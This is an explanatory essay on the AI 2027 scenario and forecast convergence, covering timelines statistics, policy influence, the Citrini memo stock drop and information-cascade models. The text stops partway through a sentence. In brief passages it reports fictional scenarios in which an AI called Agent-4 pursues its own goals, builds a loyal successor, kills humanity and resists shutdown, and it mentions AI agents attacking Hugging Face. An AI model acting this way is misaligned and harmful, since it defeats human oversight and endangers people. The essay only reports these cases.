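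5. Staff find signs that Agent-4 has goals of its own. The Chinese are only two months behind, so shutting it down could cost OpenBrain the lead.

In the "race" ending, a committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to keep using an AI called Agent-4. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to it, and the AIs eventually kill everyone with a biological weapon. The authors wrote this ending first, then added a more hopeful "slowdown" ending that starts from roughly the same premises. There, OpenBrain brings in outside researchers and switches to AI whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but the resulting superintelligence answers to a small committee of company leaders and officials.

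The authors did not expect events to follow this exact course. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the team wrote what it thought most likely on the large questions but had to fill in details that were each unlikely. For example, the particular goals that the AIs develop had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

### Why the title year was not the authors' middle estimate

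Many people took the title as a date. *The New York Times* ran Douthat's (2025) interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". The forecasters meant 2027 as the mode, the single most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance, were later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the April 2025 medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI) as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. The team defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Alexander's launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

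The mode and the median differ when a distribution is skewed. The wait for AGI cannot be shorter than zero, but it could last for decades, so the late side of the distribution has a long tail. A common way to describe such a wait is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. If M is the median wait in years and σ measures the spread, then

Most likely wait = M × e^(−σ²)

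Mean wait = M × e^(σ²/2)

Take a forecaster who, in April 2025, has a median wait of six years and a most likely wait of two. Then e^(σ²) = 3, so σ is about 1.05. The mode falls in 2027 and the median in 2031. The mean wait is 6 × √3, or 10.4 years, which gives 2035. The yearly chances look like this:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
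|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 12% |
| 2027 | 11% | 23% |
| 2028 | 10% | 33% |
| 2029 | 8% | 41% |
| 2030 | 7% | 48% |
| 2031 | 6% | 54% |

These numbers are illustrative, chosen to match Lifland's median. A forecaster with these numbers could honestly put 2027 in a title as the most likely year for AGI while believing there was a 77% chance that it would come later.

The tail also has a cause specific to AI. The AI Futures Project told a reader that computing power and research staff will probably grow more slowly in later years, which spreads the possible dates of a late arrival over a longer period.

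Confusing the mode with the median made later revisions look larger than they were. Several newspapers compared the team's new medians, or model results close to them, with the old mode. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was the end of 2030, about three and a half years after the old mode of mid-2027, but his median had moved by only about two and a half years. The authors added a clarification to the website in November 2025 and admitted that they had not displayed their old medians very prominently.

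People who know AI 2027 only by its title will all misread it in the same direction, expecting AGI earlier than its authors estimate, so their errors will be correlated.

### Who in government read or used it

Evidence of AI 2027's influence comes in four grades, from weakest to strongest: somebody read the scenario, cited it, used it in an exercise, or changed a decision because of it.

There is good evidence that *AI 2027* was read in government. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance had read it. Vance has publicly discussed pausing AI development, but he worried that a pause would help China. Commentators disagree about whether this counts as a success for the scenario. Rivalry with China had shaped American technology policy for a decade, so he may have interpreted the scenario to fit an existing view.

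Officials and legislators have also cited AI 2027, though less often than its fame might suggest. In a House of Lords debate on 22 January 2026, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a member asked how the British government was preparing for the risks highlighted by "analyses such as AI 2027". The minister described the AI Security Institute and its international partners but did not discuss the scenario.

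The AI Futures Project has turned *AI 2027* into a tabletop exercise. A participant describes one session in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Each player takes the role of someone with influence over AI, a member of the team runs the game, and AI improves at the pace given in the scenario. The players' decisions can lead to endings that are not in the scenario. The title suggests that the game changed at least one participant's thinking, but it is not evidence about government plans.

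An AI exercise set in 2027 may not have been influenced by AI 2027. On 21 July 2026, members of two committees of the US House of Representatives played an AI exercise whose scenario began in summer 2027. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, shows that this was the center's own exercise about Chinese cyberattacks.

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that the United States has built "our entire national policy" around an idea that never had a sound basis, and that Washington's talking points echo the scenario's. He does not identify a decision that would have been different without the scenario, and the talking points could have come from elsewhere. Kokotajlo and colleagues themselves noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted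 AGI within five years, and an official who repeats that prediction could have heard it from any of them. No public account appears to trace a government decision to *AI 2027*.

Kokotajlo, an AI 2027 author, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on disaster management on 30 September 2026. In his spoken statement, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he guessed that there was about a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research and development by the end of 2028. He asked Congress for much more transparency about what happens inside AI companies, and for a shift of computing power away from automating AI research, which by recent estimates takes about half of what OpenAI and Anthropic use. He suggested 10% as an example.

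Kokotajlo did not mention *AI 2027* in this statement. He relied mostly on a real incident, in which about a thousand AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) also linked the alarm in Congress that month to warnings from Anthropic insiders. The scenario probably helped make Kokotajlo well known, but its effect on senators would be hard to separate from the effects of the attack and the warnings.

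### What a vivid story does to estimates

A story could change what its readers expect even without a documented decision. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked some people before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than did those who imagined a Ford victory. He found a similar effect when people imagined a college football team's season. The participants had received no new evidence about the election or the team.

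Added detail can make a story more convincing even as it makes it less probable. If the main plot of a scenario has a 20% chance, and a particular AI goal has a 15% chance given that plot, the two together have a 3% chance. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed that even professional forecasters get this wrong. At a conference in 1982, half of a group of 115 forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year. The other half estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for a suspension and 0.47% for an invasion followed by a suspension, although the second cannot be more probable than the first. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by providing a reason for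 it.

*AI 2027* supplies many such reasons, so it might have the same effect on a much larger scale. But these experiments used a few sentences or a brief imagination exercise, and measured the effect immediately. They do not show how much a long document with footnotes influences an official who has read about AI for years, or whether the effect lasts until the next budget.

Other experiments suggest that one remedy is to use contrasting scenarios, such as GO-Science's, instead of a single story. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, found that people who explained one possible outcome became less biased towards it if they also considered another plausible outcome, even one that was not its opposite. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, reported that working through several scenarios could widen the ranges people gave for uncertain quantities.

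*AI 2027* has two endings, which diverge only in autumn 2027, after AI has taken over most AI research. They differ on whether humans keep control but share the same timeline for the arrival of AGI. If the results of the experiments apply here, the second ending should reduce readers' overconfidence about doom more than their overconfidence about when AGI will arrive.

No published experiment seems to have measured people's beliefs before and after they read an AI scenario. Researchers could run one without much difficulty. They could ask several hundred officials to estimate the chance of AGI by 2028, 2035 and 2050, give a random half of them *AI 2027* and the rest a text of similar length, then ask again that day and three months later. If the scenario makes people's expectations more alike, its readers' answers should end up closer together than the other group's. A change in the average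 alone would not show this, because everyone could expect AGI two years earlier and still disagree as much as before.

### Whether forecasts have converged

Forecasts in late 2026 still differ by decades, but they concern different milestones, so their dates are not all directly comparable. Several use the AI Futures Project's "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

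| Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, September 2026 | AI companies automate AI research and development | About 50% by the end of 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median of mid-2030 |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047 |
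| Experts, April–May 2026 | The same | Median of 2050 |

The coder medians come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The last two estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Both groups answered on the assumption that the milestone arrives this century, so their unconditional medians would be later. They also answered before the autumn's AI results in mathematics. Erdil, an AI researcher, gave the 2040 date in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

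These estimates can all be consistent because they are for different milestones. Someone might expect AI to automate AI research in 2028 but take another twenty years to outdo the best lawyers, teachers and managers at every part of their jobs. Comparing estimates for the same milestone would show more about how much forecasters disagree, even if there were fewer estimates to compare.

The closest match is between Kokotajlo and Erdil. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave about 50% for automated AI research by the same date. Erdil's milestone is more demanding, which probably explains part of the gap. Their views may therefore be closer than the dates 2028 and 2040 suggest, and both would have reason to prepare for a fast transition.

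Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to interpret the evidence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares Lifland with Mechanize, a company Erdil co-founded. A crucial difference between the two is how far they trust benchmark scores to measure progress towards human-level AI. This helps explain why Sarma and colleagues saw people disagree sharply when looking at the same data.

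People who worked closely with the team also disagreed with it. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, co-authored the timelines forecast behind *AI 2027* but expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the AI Futures forecasters did. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a safety researcher expected Anthropic's prediction to prove clearly false by mid-2027.

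To test for convergence, one needs the same people's answers to the same question over several years. The AI Futures Project has published such a record for its own two main forecasters. Their median dates for AGI were:

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | 31 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 21 years |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 years |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 years |
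| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 | 4 years |

They began the first draft of *AI 2027* in January 2024. By the time they published it, the gap between their forecasts had fallen from eleven years to three, almost entirely because Lifland changed his. Some of that change must reflect evidence that both saw, since AI improved faster than Lifland had expected. But this is the clearest case of convergence around *AI 2027*, and it occurred among the people who wrote it. After publication, they both moved their dates later, and the gap widened slightly.

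### Whom the forecasters follow

Lifland has described some of the influences on his AGI forecasts. In 2021 his dates roughly matched those of Holden Karnofsky, a well-known writer on AI risk. In mid-2024 he moved his median from 2038 to 2035, at least partly, he thinks, because he had spent time around people who expected AGI sooner. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028, mainly because he was convinced by an argument from Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic.

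A small survey suggests that this pattern extends beyond the team. In October 2022, Clarke and McCaffary (2023), in *Deference on AI Timelines*, asked readers of two online forums whose views on AI timelines they deferred to most. The 91 respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on the subject. Kokotajlo was in the next group, along with Karnofsky, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Anyone could answer, so the sample represents only people interested enough to respond. The survey also predates *AI 2027*, so Kokotajlo was already a common source for other people's timelines before he became famous.

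Sometimes one can calculate what deference does to a forecast. In August 2026 the team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) introduced a simple way to date the automated coder. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, so an uplift of 2 means that they work twice as fast. The method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles every d months:

Months to go = d × log₂[(target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1)]

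Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and the target at 20, which requires log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. He read surveys of Anthropic staff as implying a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would reach the target in about 15 months, in late 2027. He instead used 5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. This lengthened the forecast to about 21 months and moved the date back roughly half a year, to spring 2028.

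That may well have made the forecast better, since both colleagues know the subject. But anyone who then treats Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt as three independent sources will count some of the same judgment more than once. The same problem can occur within one person's forecast. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident when three methods, based on uplift, company revenue and METR's time horizons, gave him nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, and the team acknowledged that its existing views might have biased such choices. If the three methods' errors had a correlation of 0.8, the methods together would be worth only about 1.2 independent ones.

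In April 2026, the *AI 2027* team counted AI company researchers' continued belief in early automation as a minor reason for earlier dates, while noting that many other researchers expect it to take longer. If the company researchers have read *AI 2027*, the team may be treating some of its own opinion as independent evidence. There is better evidence from economic forecasters on how such feedback loops grow into cascades.

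### Criticisms, concessions and a partial scorecard

Marcus calls *AI 2027* "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He accepts that events could conceivably unfold that way but thinks the probability is very small. He also argues that such stories help AI companies raise money by making AGI seem imminent. The authors agree that the exact story is improbable, but argue that concrete predictions let people check later who was right. They also encouraged critics to write competing scenarios and planned to offer thousands of dollars in prizes for the best.

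Some people wrote alternatives to *AI 2027*. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) starts from the observation that several American companies are close together, whereas in *AI 2027* one company is far ahead. In this version, OpenBrain's two main rivals are a month behind, and Agent-4 resists when OpenBrain tries to shut it down. A famous scenario can lead people to consider more futures, although those futures tend to be variations on the same plot.

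The timelines model behind the story drew more technical objections. After one detailed critique, the authors conceded that a graph they had posted did not represent their model's typical path to superhuman coders in March 2027. They also dropped one of their arguments for faster-than-exponential growth. Lifland had already allowed for such mistakes by setting his own median for superhuman coders at 2030, later than the model's December 2028, and he now favors the later date.

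When Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI reached 2030, Marcus took it as a concession that AGI probably would not arrive this decade. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House policy adviser, was angry at having been misled. In April 2026, however, the AI Futures Project moved its median AGI forecasts about a year and a half earlier, putting Kokotajlo's near the middle of 2029. In August it judged that AI was advancing at 70–90% of the pace depicted in AI 2027.

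The *AI 2027* team thinks its early-2026 chapter, about AI taking over coding, was "very on-point". The mid-2026 chapter did worse because the team saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects or made computing power a top priority. So far, a planner would have done fairly well relying on *AI 2027* for technical trends, but not for Chinese policy.

Krishnan's reaction suggests one way that plans might fail together. If many officials treat 2027 as a deadline and nothing dramatic happens that year, they may all dismiss later warnings, including good ones, even though a quiet 2027 was always the most likely result under the illustrative distribution above.

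### Scenarios as a test for policies

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, argues that many proposals sound sensible until somebody tries to write a plausible story in which they work. This is the project's best argument for writing scenarios, and it does not depend on AI 2027's dates. One example is the proposal to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI. Displaced office staff might move into manual work, but the writer then has to explain how long AI will take to master robotics and whether there are enough manual jobs for everyone.

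While writing the story, the team also found a gap in its idea that the United States and China should agree on a pause before either had superhuman coders. The team realised that each country would need technology to check that the other was complying, and that much of it did not exist, so it went back and added an emergency programme to develop it.

Relying on one scenario to test policies is risky because a policy's score depends on the scenario. For example, legal liability for AI developers does little in *AI 2027* because OpenBrain loses control of Agent-4 before any court could act. The team acknowledges that the same law might do a great deal in a future where the main danger is criminals misusing AI. If every legislator tested bills against *AI 2027* alone, they would tend to favour the same measures against a race between superpowers and neglect the same measures against fraud.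 The team calls anchoring on one scenario perhaps the biggest risk of testing policies this way, and recommends policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds.

AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a "Plan A" in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a race. In the scenario, companies publish their AI research, dozens of them catch up with the leaders, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. The project contrasts the plan with four alternatives.

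The 2040 in the title is the plan's target date, though someone who compares it with *AI 2027* could conclude that the team has postponed its forecast by thirteen years. The team still expects companies to build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years if nobody intervenes. They call the document "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", and Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending a good policy even to an audience that would probably not listen.

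Kokotajlo's two requests to the Senate differ in how much they depend on his forecast. Better information about AI companies would be useful whether AI research is automated in 2028 or 2045, and it would help legislators find out which is more likely. Cutting the share of computing power used for AI research from half to 10% depends more on the date. If automation is close, the cut allows more time to make the technology safer. If automation is decades away, the cut delays useful research to prevent a danger that was not imminent. A government that adopted it would want evidence for the date that does not all come from the same few forecasters.

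## The Citrini memo and the stock market in February 2026

It is hard to tell whether *AI 2027* changed any official's plans, but investors' reactions to a scenario are easier to observe because their trades move prices within hours. On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published a fictional memo from June 2028 in which AI has caused an economic crisis. US share prices fell the next day, and shares of several companies in the memo fell much further than the market.

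### The memo and the falls

Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) opens with US unemployment at 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, down 38% from its peak in October 2026. The story runs as follows:

1. AI coding tools let companies build software that they used to buy. Software firms lose revenue, lay off staff and spend the savings on more AI.
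2. AI agents start shopping for consumers. They compare every delivery app, which ruins DoorDash's business, and avoid card fees, which hurts American Express.
3. Laid-off office workers spend less. The top 10% of earners account for more than half of consumer spending, so demand drops sharply and other companies cut staff too.
4. Software companies default on loans from private lenders. Investment firms such as KKR own life insurers and have put policyholders' savings into such loans, so the losses reach ordinary households.
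5. By June 2028, even borrowers with excellent credit records are falling behind on their mortgages.

Citrini called the memo "a scenario, not a prediction" and wrote that some of it would certainly not happen. But the memo included invented Bloomberg and Financial Times headlines about real companies, and Fortune (2026) warned that people might come to treat the story as fact.

On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1.0%, the Nasdaq 1.1% and the Dow 1.7%. Some companies fell much further:

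| Company | Business | In the memo? | Fall on 23 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| KKR | Private equity | Yes | 8.9% |
| Capital One | Credit cards | Yes | 8.8% |
| American Express | Credit cards | Yes | 7.2% |
| DoorDash | Food delivery | Yes | 6.6% |
| Blue Owl | Private lending | Yes | 3.4% |
| IBM | Computing | No | 13.1% |
| Datadog | Software | No | 11.3% |
| Expedia | Travel booking | No | 7.4% |
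| Ares | Private equity and lending | No | 7.0% |

Most of these figures come from Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026). The DoorDash figure is from CNN, cited in Observational Epidemiology's *Traders who have ignored threats to Fed independence, erratic trade policy* (2026), a blog post that dismissed the memo as "fan fiction". The S&P 500 rose 0.8% on Tuesday, recovering about three-quarters of Monday's loss.

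### How much of the fall the memo caused

Several market commentators partly blamed the memo for that day's sell-off. Nazareth, in *Stocks hit by AI-disruption fears as IBM tumbles*, linked it to the falls in technology, delivery and payment shares. Sosnick (2026), a strategist at Interactive Brokers, wrote at midday that it was "said to be" the proximate cause of the sell-off. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

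But investors had other bad news. On Saturday President Trump had raised a new tariff on imports from 10% to 15%, and CBA Newsroom's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026) listed this first among the causes. Shares in Nike and other companies that rely on foreign factories also fell. Blue Owl had restricted withdrawals the week before, which hurt investment firms like KKR. IBM had its largest one-day fall since October 2000 after Anthropic announced that its Claude Code tool could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM machines.

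Fear of AI was moving share prices before the memo. On 12 February the S&P 500 fell 1.6%, more than on 23 February, as investors sold companies that AI might displace, according to Choe's *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (2026).

The table gives little sign that being named in the memo made a company's shares fall further. Ares fell twice as far as Blue Owl, though Citrini mentioned only Blue Owl. This is a weak test, because market reports pick out the companies that fell furthest, and because the memo could have hurt Expedia without naming it, since travel booking sites are among the first businesses harmed in its scenario. *Stock Market Update* does not mention Citrini, but it attributes the falls in American Express and Capital One to fears that AI would slow spending by high earners, which is close to Citrini's argument.

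Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, measured share prices over the three trading days around 24 February. Companies that maintain old computer systems fell 6.4% relative to a group of software and infrastructure firms, and banks, insurers and payment companies fell 2.6%. Gong was studying Anthropic's announcements, but the memo came out in the same few days, so the results can't separate their effects.

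The memo probably contributed to the falls in delivery and payment shares, but there is little reason to think it caused the fall in IBM's. Nobody has estimated how much it contributed to the fall in the whole index. A better test would pair each company named in the memo with a similar company that the memo didn't mention and compare their share prices minute by minute.

### The reply from Citadel Securities

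The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, on 24 February. In it, Flight (2026) observed that economists struggle to forecast employment even two months ahead. Job postings for software engineers were up 11% on the year before, and in a survey, the share of people using AI at work every day was roughly stable.

Citadel Securities (2026) also argued that the memo confused how fast AI improves with how fast companies adopt it. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power than companies now use. If the extra demand made computing more expensive than labour for some tasks, companies would keep using people for those tasks.

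The firm's main economic argument was that output cannot keep rising while demand collapses, because somebody must buy whatever the economy produces. If wages fall, investment, government spending, exports or spending out of profits has to make up the difference. This is a good objection to the early part of Citrini's story, in which output booms but never reaches consumers. It is less effective against the later part, in which output shrinks in a recession.

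Citrini's scenario also has some historical support. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes the "Engels' pause", a period around 1800 when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. Something similar could happen with AI, which would reduce workers' share of income but would not by itself produce a crash.

### Why investors may follow a text they doubt

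An investor who thought the memo was nonsense could still have had a reason to sell American Express on Monday, because other investors might believe it, or expect others to believe it, and sell first.

This is how a focal point works. Two friends who lose each other at a fair, without phones, may both walk to the big wheel because each guesses that the other will think of it, even if it is no better a meeting place than the ticket office. Similarly, many investors may have worried privately about AI and card fees without knowing which shares the others would sell. Once they had all read the same memo, and knew that the others had too, American Express was an obvious guess. An investor's own research, however good, is less useful for this purpose because nobody else has seen it.

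The economist John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper beauty contest in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers will pick. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, turned the comparison into a model. Each investor is trying to estimate a true value, such as what a company is worth. Everyone sees the same public signal, y, and each investor also has a private signal, x. Both signals equal the true value plus a random error. A signal's precision is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so a more precise signal tends to be closer to the truth. If the public signal has precision a and the private signals have precision b, then

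Best estimate of the true value = (ay + bx) / (a + b)

Investors also want to act like the others, and c, which lies between 0 and 1, is the weight they put on doing so:

Action = (1 − c) × best estimate + c × expected average action

Suppose everyone gives the private signal a weight of k and the public signal a weight of 1 − k. An investor trying to predict the average action already knows y, but has to guess what the others' private signals are on average. The best guess is the investor's own best estimate of the true value. The expected average action is therefore k × best estimate + (1 − k) × y. Putting this into the equation for the action gives the weight on the private signal:

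k = (1 − c + ck) × b / (a + b)

Solving for k leaves the public signal with this weight:

1 − k = a / [a + b(1 − c)]

If the two signals are equally precise (a = b = 1) and investors don't care about matching one another (c = 0), the public signal gets a weight of 0.5. If c = 0.8, its weight rises to 1/1.2, or about 0.83, although it is no more accurate than before. Suppose the memo implies that a company is worth 12% less, and an investor's own research implies no change. With c = 0, the investor would mark the shares down by 6%. With c = 0.8, the investor would mark them down by 10%, even without panicking or reasoning badly.

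The model also shows what happens to investors' errors. For a = b = 1, the results are:

| What investors do | Weight on the public signal | One investor's average squared error | Average squared error of a very large group's mean | Correlation between two investors' errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the public signal | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Weigh both signals by precision | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
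| Also try to match others (c = 0.8) | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

Even investors who overreact to the public signal are individually more accurate than those who ignore it. But their errors become so similar that, by the formula for the effective number, no crowd of them is worth more than about 1.04 independent investors. The group's average view gets worse, and a market price probably resembles the average view more than any one investor's. (The zero in the first row assumes that private errors are unrelated and cancel out. Morris and Shin acknowledged that real investors' private information often shares some of its sources.)

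### When better public information does harm

Morris and Shin also found that making public information more precise could leave people further from the truth on average, because they would rely on it even more. Some readers took this as an argument for central banks to reveal less. Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment with the same main title, worked out how rarely it would happen in their model. Greater public precision does harm only if

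a/b < (2c − 1)(1 − c)

The right-hand side is at most 1/8, at c = 0.75. More precision in the public signal can therefore do harm only if that signal is less than one-eighth as precise as each person's private signal, so that its typical error is at least 2.8 times as large. If c is 0.5 or less, more precision never does harm. Svensson thought it extremely unlikely that a central bank, with its large staff and access to data, would know so much less than a single investor.

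A different threshold determines whether a public signal is better than none. People do worse with the signal if a is below b(2c − 1). When c = 0.8, they do worse with any public signal that is less than 60% as precise as the private ones.

Morris, Shin and Tong accepted Svensson's conclusions in their reply, *Social Value of Public Information*, but noted that this second threshold approaches the full precision of private information when c is close to 1. They also questioned the original result's assumption that errors in public and private signals are unrelated. If everybody accepts the same mistaken conventional wisdom, a central bank's best estimate may contain that mistake too. In their example, the bank could sometimes do better by publishing a less precise estimate that avoided the shared error.

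Hellwig reached a different conclusion using a model of firms setting prices, in which public announcements always help. Lustenberger and Rossi (2018) tested the theory on survey forecasts in *The Social Value of Information* and found that more precise public information about interest rates helped in half the countries they studied.

### Which condition fits AI scenarios

For the memo, the answer depends on what investors were trying to estimate. A specialist who has followed American Express for years knows far more about its next quarter than a reader can learn from Citrini, so the memo could well be less than one-eighth as precise as the specialist's own information. Hardly anyone has good private information about what AI will do to the American economy by 2028, so the memo may compare better on that question. Investors also differ in how much weight they put on matching others. A trader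 who plans to sell within the week cares much more about what other traders will do than a pension fund that will hold the shares for twenty years.

The model assumes that a public signal is an estimate whose errors average out to zero. Citrini set out to describe a bad outcome, so an investor who treated the memo as an estimate would be too pessimistic even without trying to match other investors.

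Svensson's conclusion fits government scenario sets better. A set that draws on dozens of experts is probably at least as informative as one department's own view, and a health department gains little from guessing what the transport department will assume. But the problem of shared errors, raised in the reply to Svensson, applies here too, because officials and scenario writers may have learned from the same METR charts.

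### Selling together and being wrong together

The sales on 23 February were a correlated reaction, but they were a correlated error only if investors misjudged the companies in the same direction. Shareholders may all be right to sell at once, for example when a company's drug fails its final trial.

Some selling could make sense even if investors thought the memo's scenario was unlikely. In that scenario, the S&P 500 falls 38% from a peak of nearly 8,000, to about 28% below its level just before the memo came out. If investors raised their probability of that outcome by four percentage points, and otherwise expected no change, the index would fall by about 1.1%. It fell by roughly that much on Monday, although the tariff news must account for some of the drop.

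Tuesday's rebound suggests that some of the selling was excessive, but Tuesday's buyers could have been wrong instead. In *Meme Trades, Media Amplification, and Recent “AI Scares”*, a note from the broker Stifel, O’Keeffe (2026) suggested that some recent AI-related falls were healthy corrections and others came from fear.

Citrini's story includes dated details that people can check, such as 487,000 new unemployment claims in one week of the third quarter of 2027. If that does not happen, the investors who sold may still have been right to allow for a small chance of it. Judging whether such selling is usually a mistake would require checking whether prices tend to recover across many similar scares. Even if they do, some sellers would not have made a mistake. A trader who sold American Express on Monday morning only because others were about to sell, and bought it back for less that afternoon,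 made money while pushing the price further from what the trader thought the company was worth.

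## Why economic forecasters move together

It will take years to learn whether the investors who sold on 23 February 2026 had misjudged AI, but economic forecasts have a much longer record. Economists publish them every month, and statistics offices later report what the economy did. Economists tend to miss the same recessions. They may be copying one another or all relying on the same statistics, which give little warning.

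### Recessions that almost nobody forecast

Consensus Forecasts is a monthly survey that averages private economists' growth forecasts for each country. The economist Prakash Loungani examined its forecasts for 1989 to 1998 in *How Accurate Are Private Sector Forecasts* and concluded that "the record of failure to predict recessions is virtually unblemished".

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, extended the record to 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They defined a recession as a year in which output fell, and found 153 of them, or 12% of cases. They counted a recession as predicted if the consensus forecast was for negative growth.

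| Date of the forecast | Recessions it predicted (out of 153) | False alarms (out of 1,153 other years) |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 |

The five early successes all came during or after the global financial crisis. Before the crisis, the consensus missed all 70 recessions that far ahead. In January 2008 the consensus forecast was for the US economy to grow by about 3% in 2009, and over the next two years forecasters gradually lowered it towards the actual result, a fall of about 3%.

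The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did no better, predicting 6 of the 153 recessions by April of the year before. Across all years, its errors correlated at more than 0.9 with those of the private consensus. By the formula for the effective number, a finance ministry that consulted both had the equivalent of at most about 1.05 independent forecasts.

These counts make economists look worse than they are, because a growth forecast is usually an average over the things that might happen. Suppose an economy grows by 3% in an ordinary year and shrinks by 2% in a recession. If p is the chance of a recession, then

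Expected growth = 3(1 − p) − 2p = 3 − 5p

The growth forecast is negative only if p, the probability of a recession, is above 60%. An economist who saw a 40% chance of a recession, more than three times the usual rate, would honestly forecast 1% growth, and that forecast would count as a miss in the table.

Economists also predict recessions that do not happen. In October 2022, those who answered a Wall Street Journal survey put the chance of a US recession within a year at 63% on average. Inflation was high and the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly, a combination that had often been followed by recession. The economy instead grew by more than 2% in 2023. One year without a recession does not prove a 63% forecast wrong. But many economists had expected a recession for similar reasons, so firms that froze hiring on their advice would have regretted it at the same time.

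An and colleagues offer several explanations for the missed recessions without choosing between them. Economists may lack the data or models to see a recession coming. They may lose more by wrongly predicting a recession than they gain by correctly predicting one. Or they may revise their views too slowly. None of these explanations requires economists to copy each other, but two theories explain why sensible people might also do that.

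### How an information cascade starts

In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee published a model of how people who act one after another can end up ignoring their own evidence. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published another that year and called the result an information cascade.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev take turns predicting whether a recession is coming. At the start, a recession and continued growth are equally likely. Each forecaster has private evidence that points to the correct outcome 70% of the time, and each hears the earlier predictions but not the evidence behind them.

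1. Ana has only her own evidence, so she follows it.
2. Ben can tell from Ana's call what her evidence was. If his agrees, he makes the same call. If it conflicts, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. Ana and Ben both call a recession, but Carla's evidence points to growth. The chance of two such calls is 59.5% if a recession is coming and 19.5% if it isn't, so they favour a recession by about 3 to 1. Carla's evidence favours growth by only 7 to 3. Putting these together, she finds a recession 57% likely and calls one too.
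4. Dev knows that Carla would have called a recession whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her call. He faces the same choice that she did and also follows Ana and Ben, as does everyone after him.

The same figures give the chance that the cascade is wrong. Ana and Ben are both right 59.5% of the time, both wrong 19.5% of the time, and split the other 21%. When they split, their evidence cancels out and Carla and Dev start again from the beginning. The share of wrong cascades is therefore

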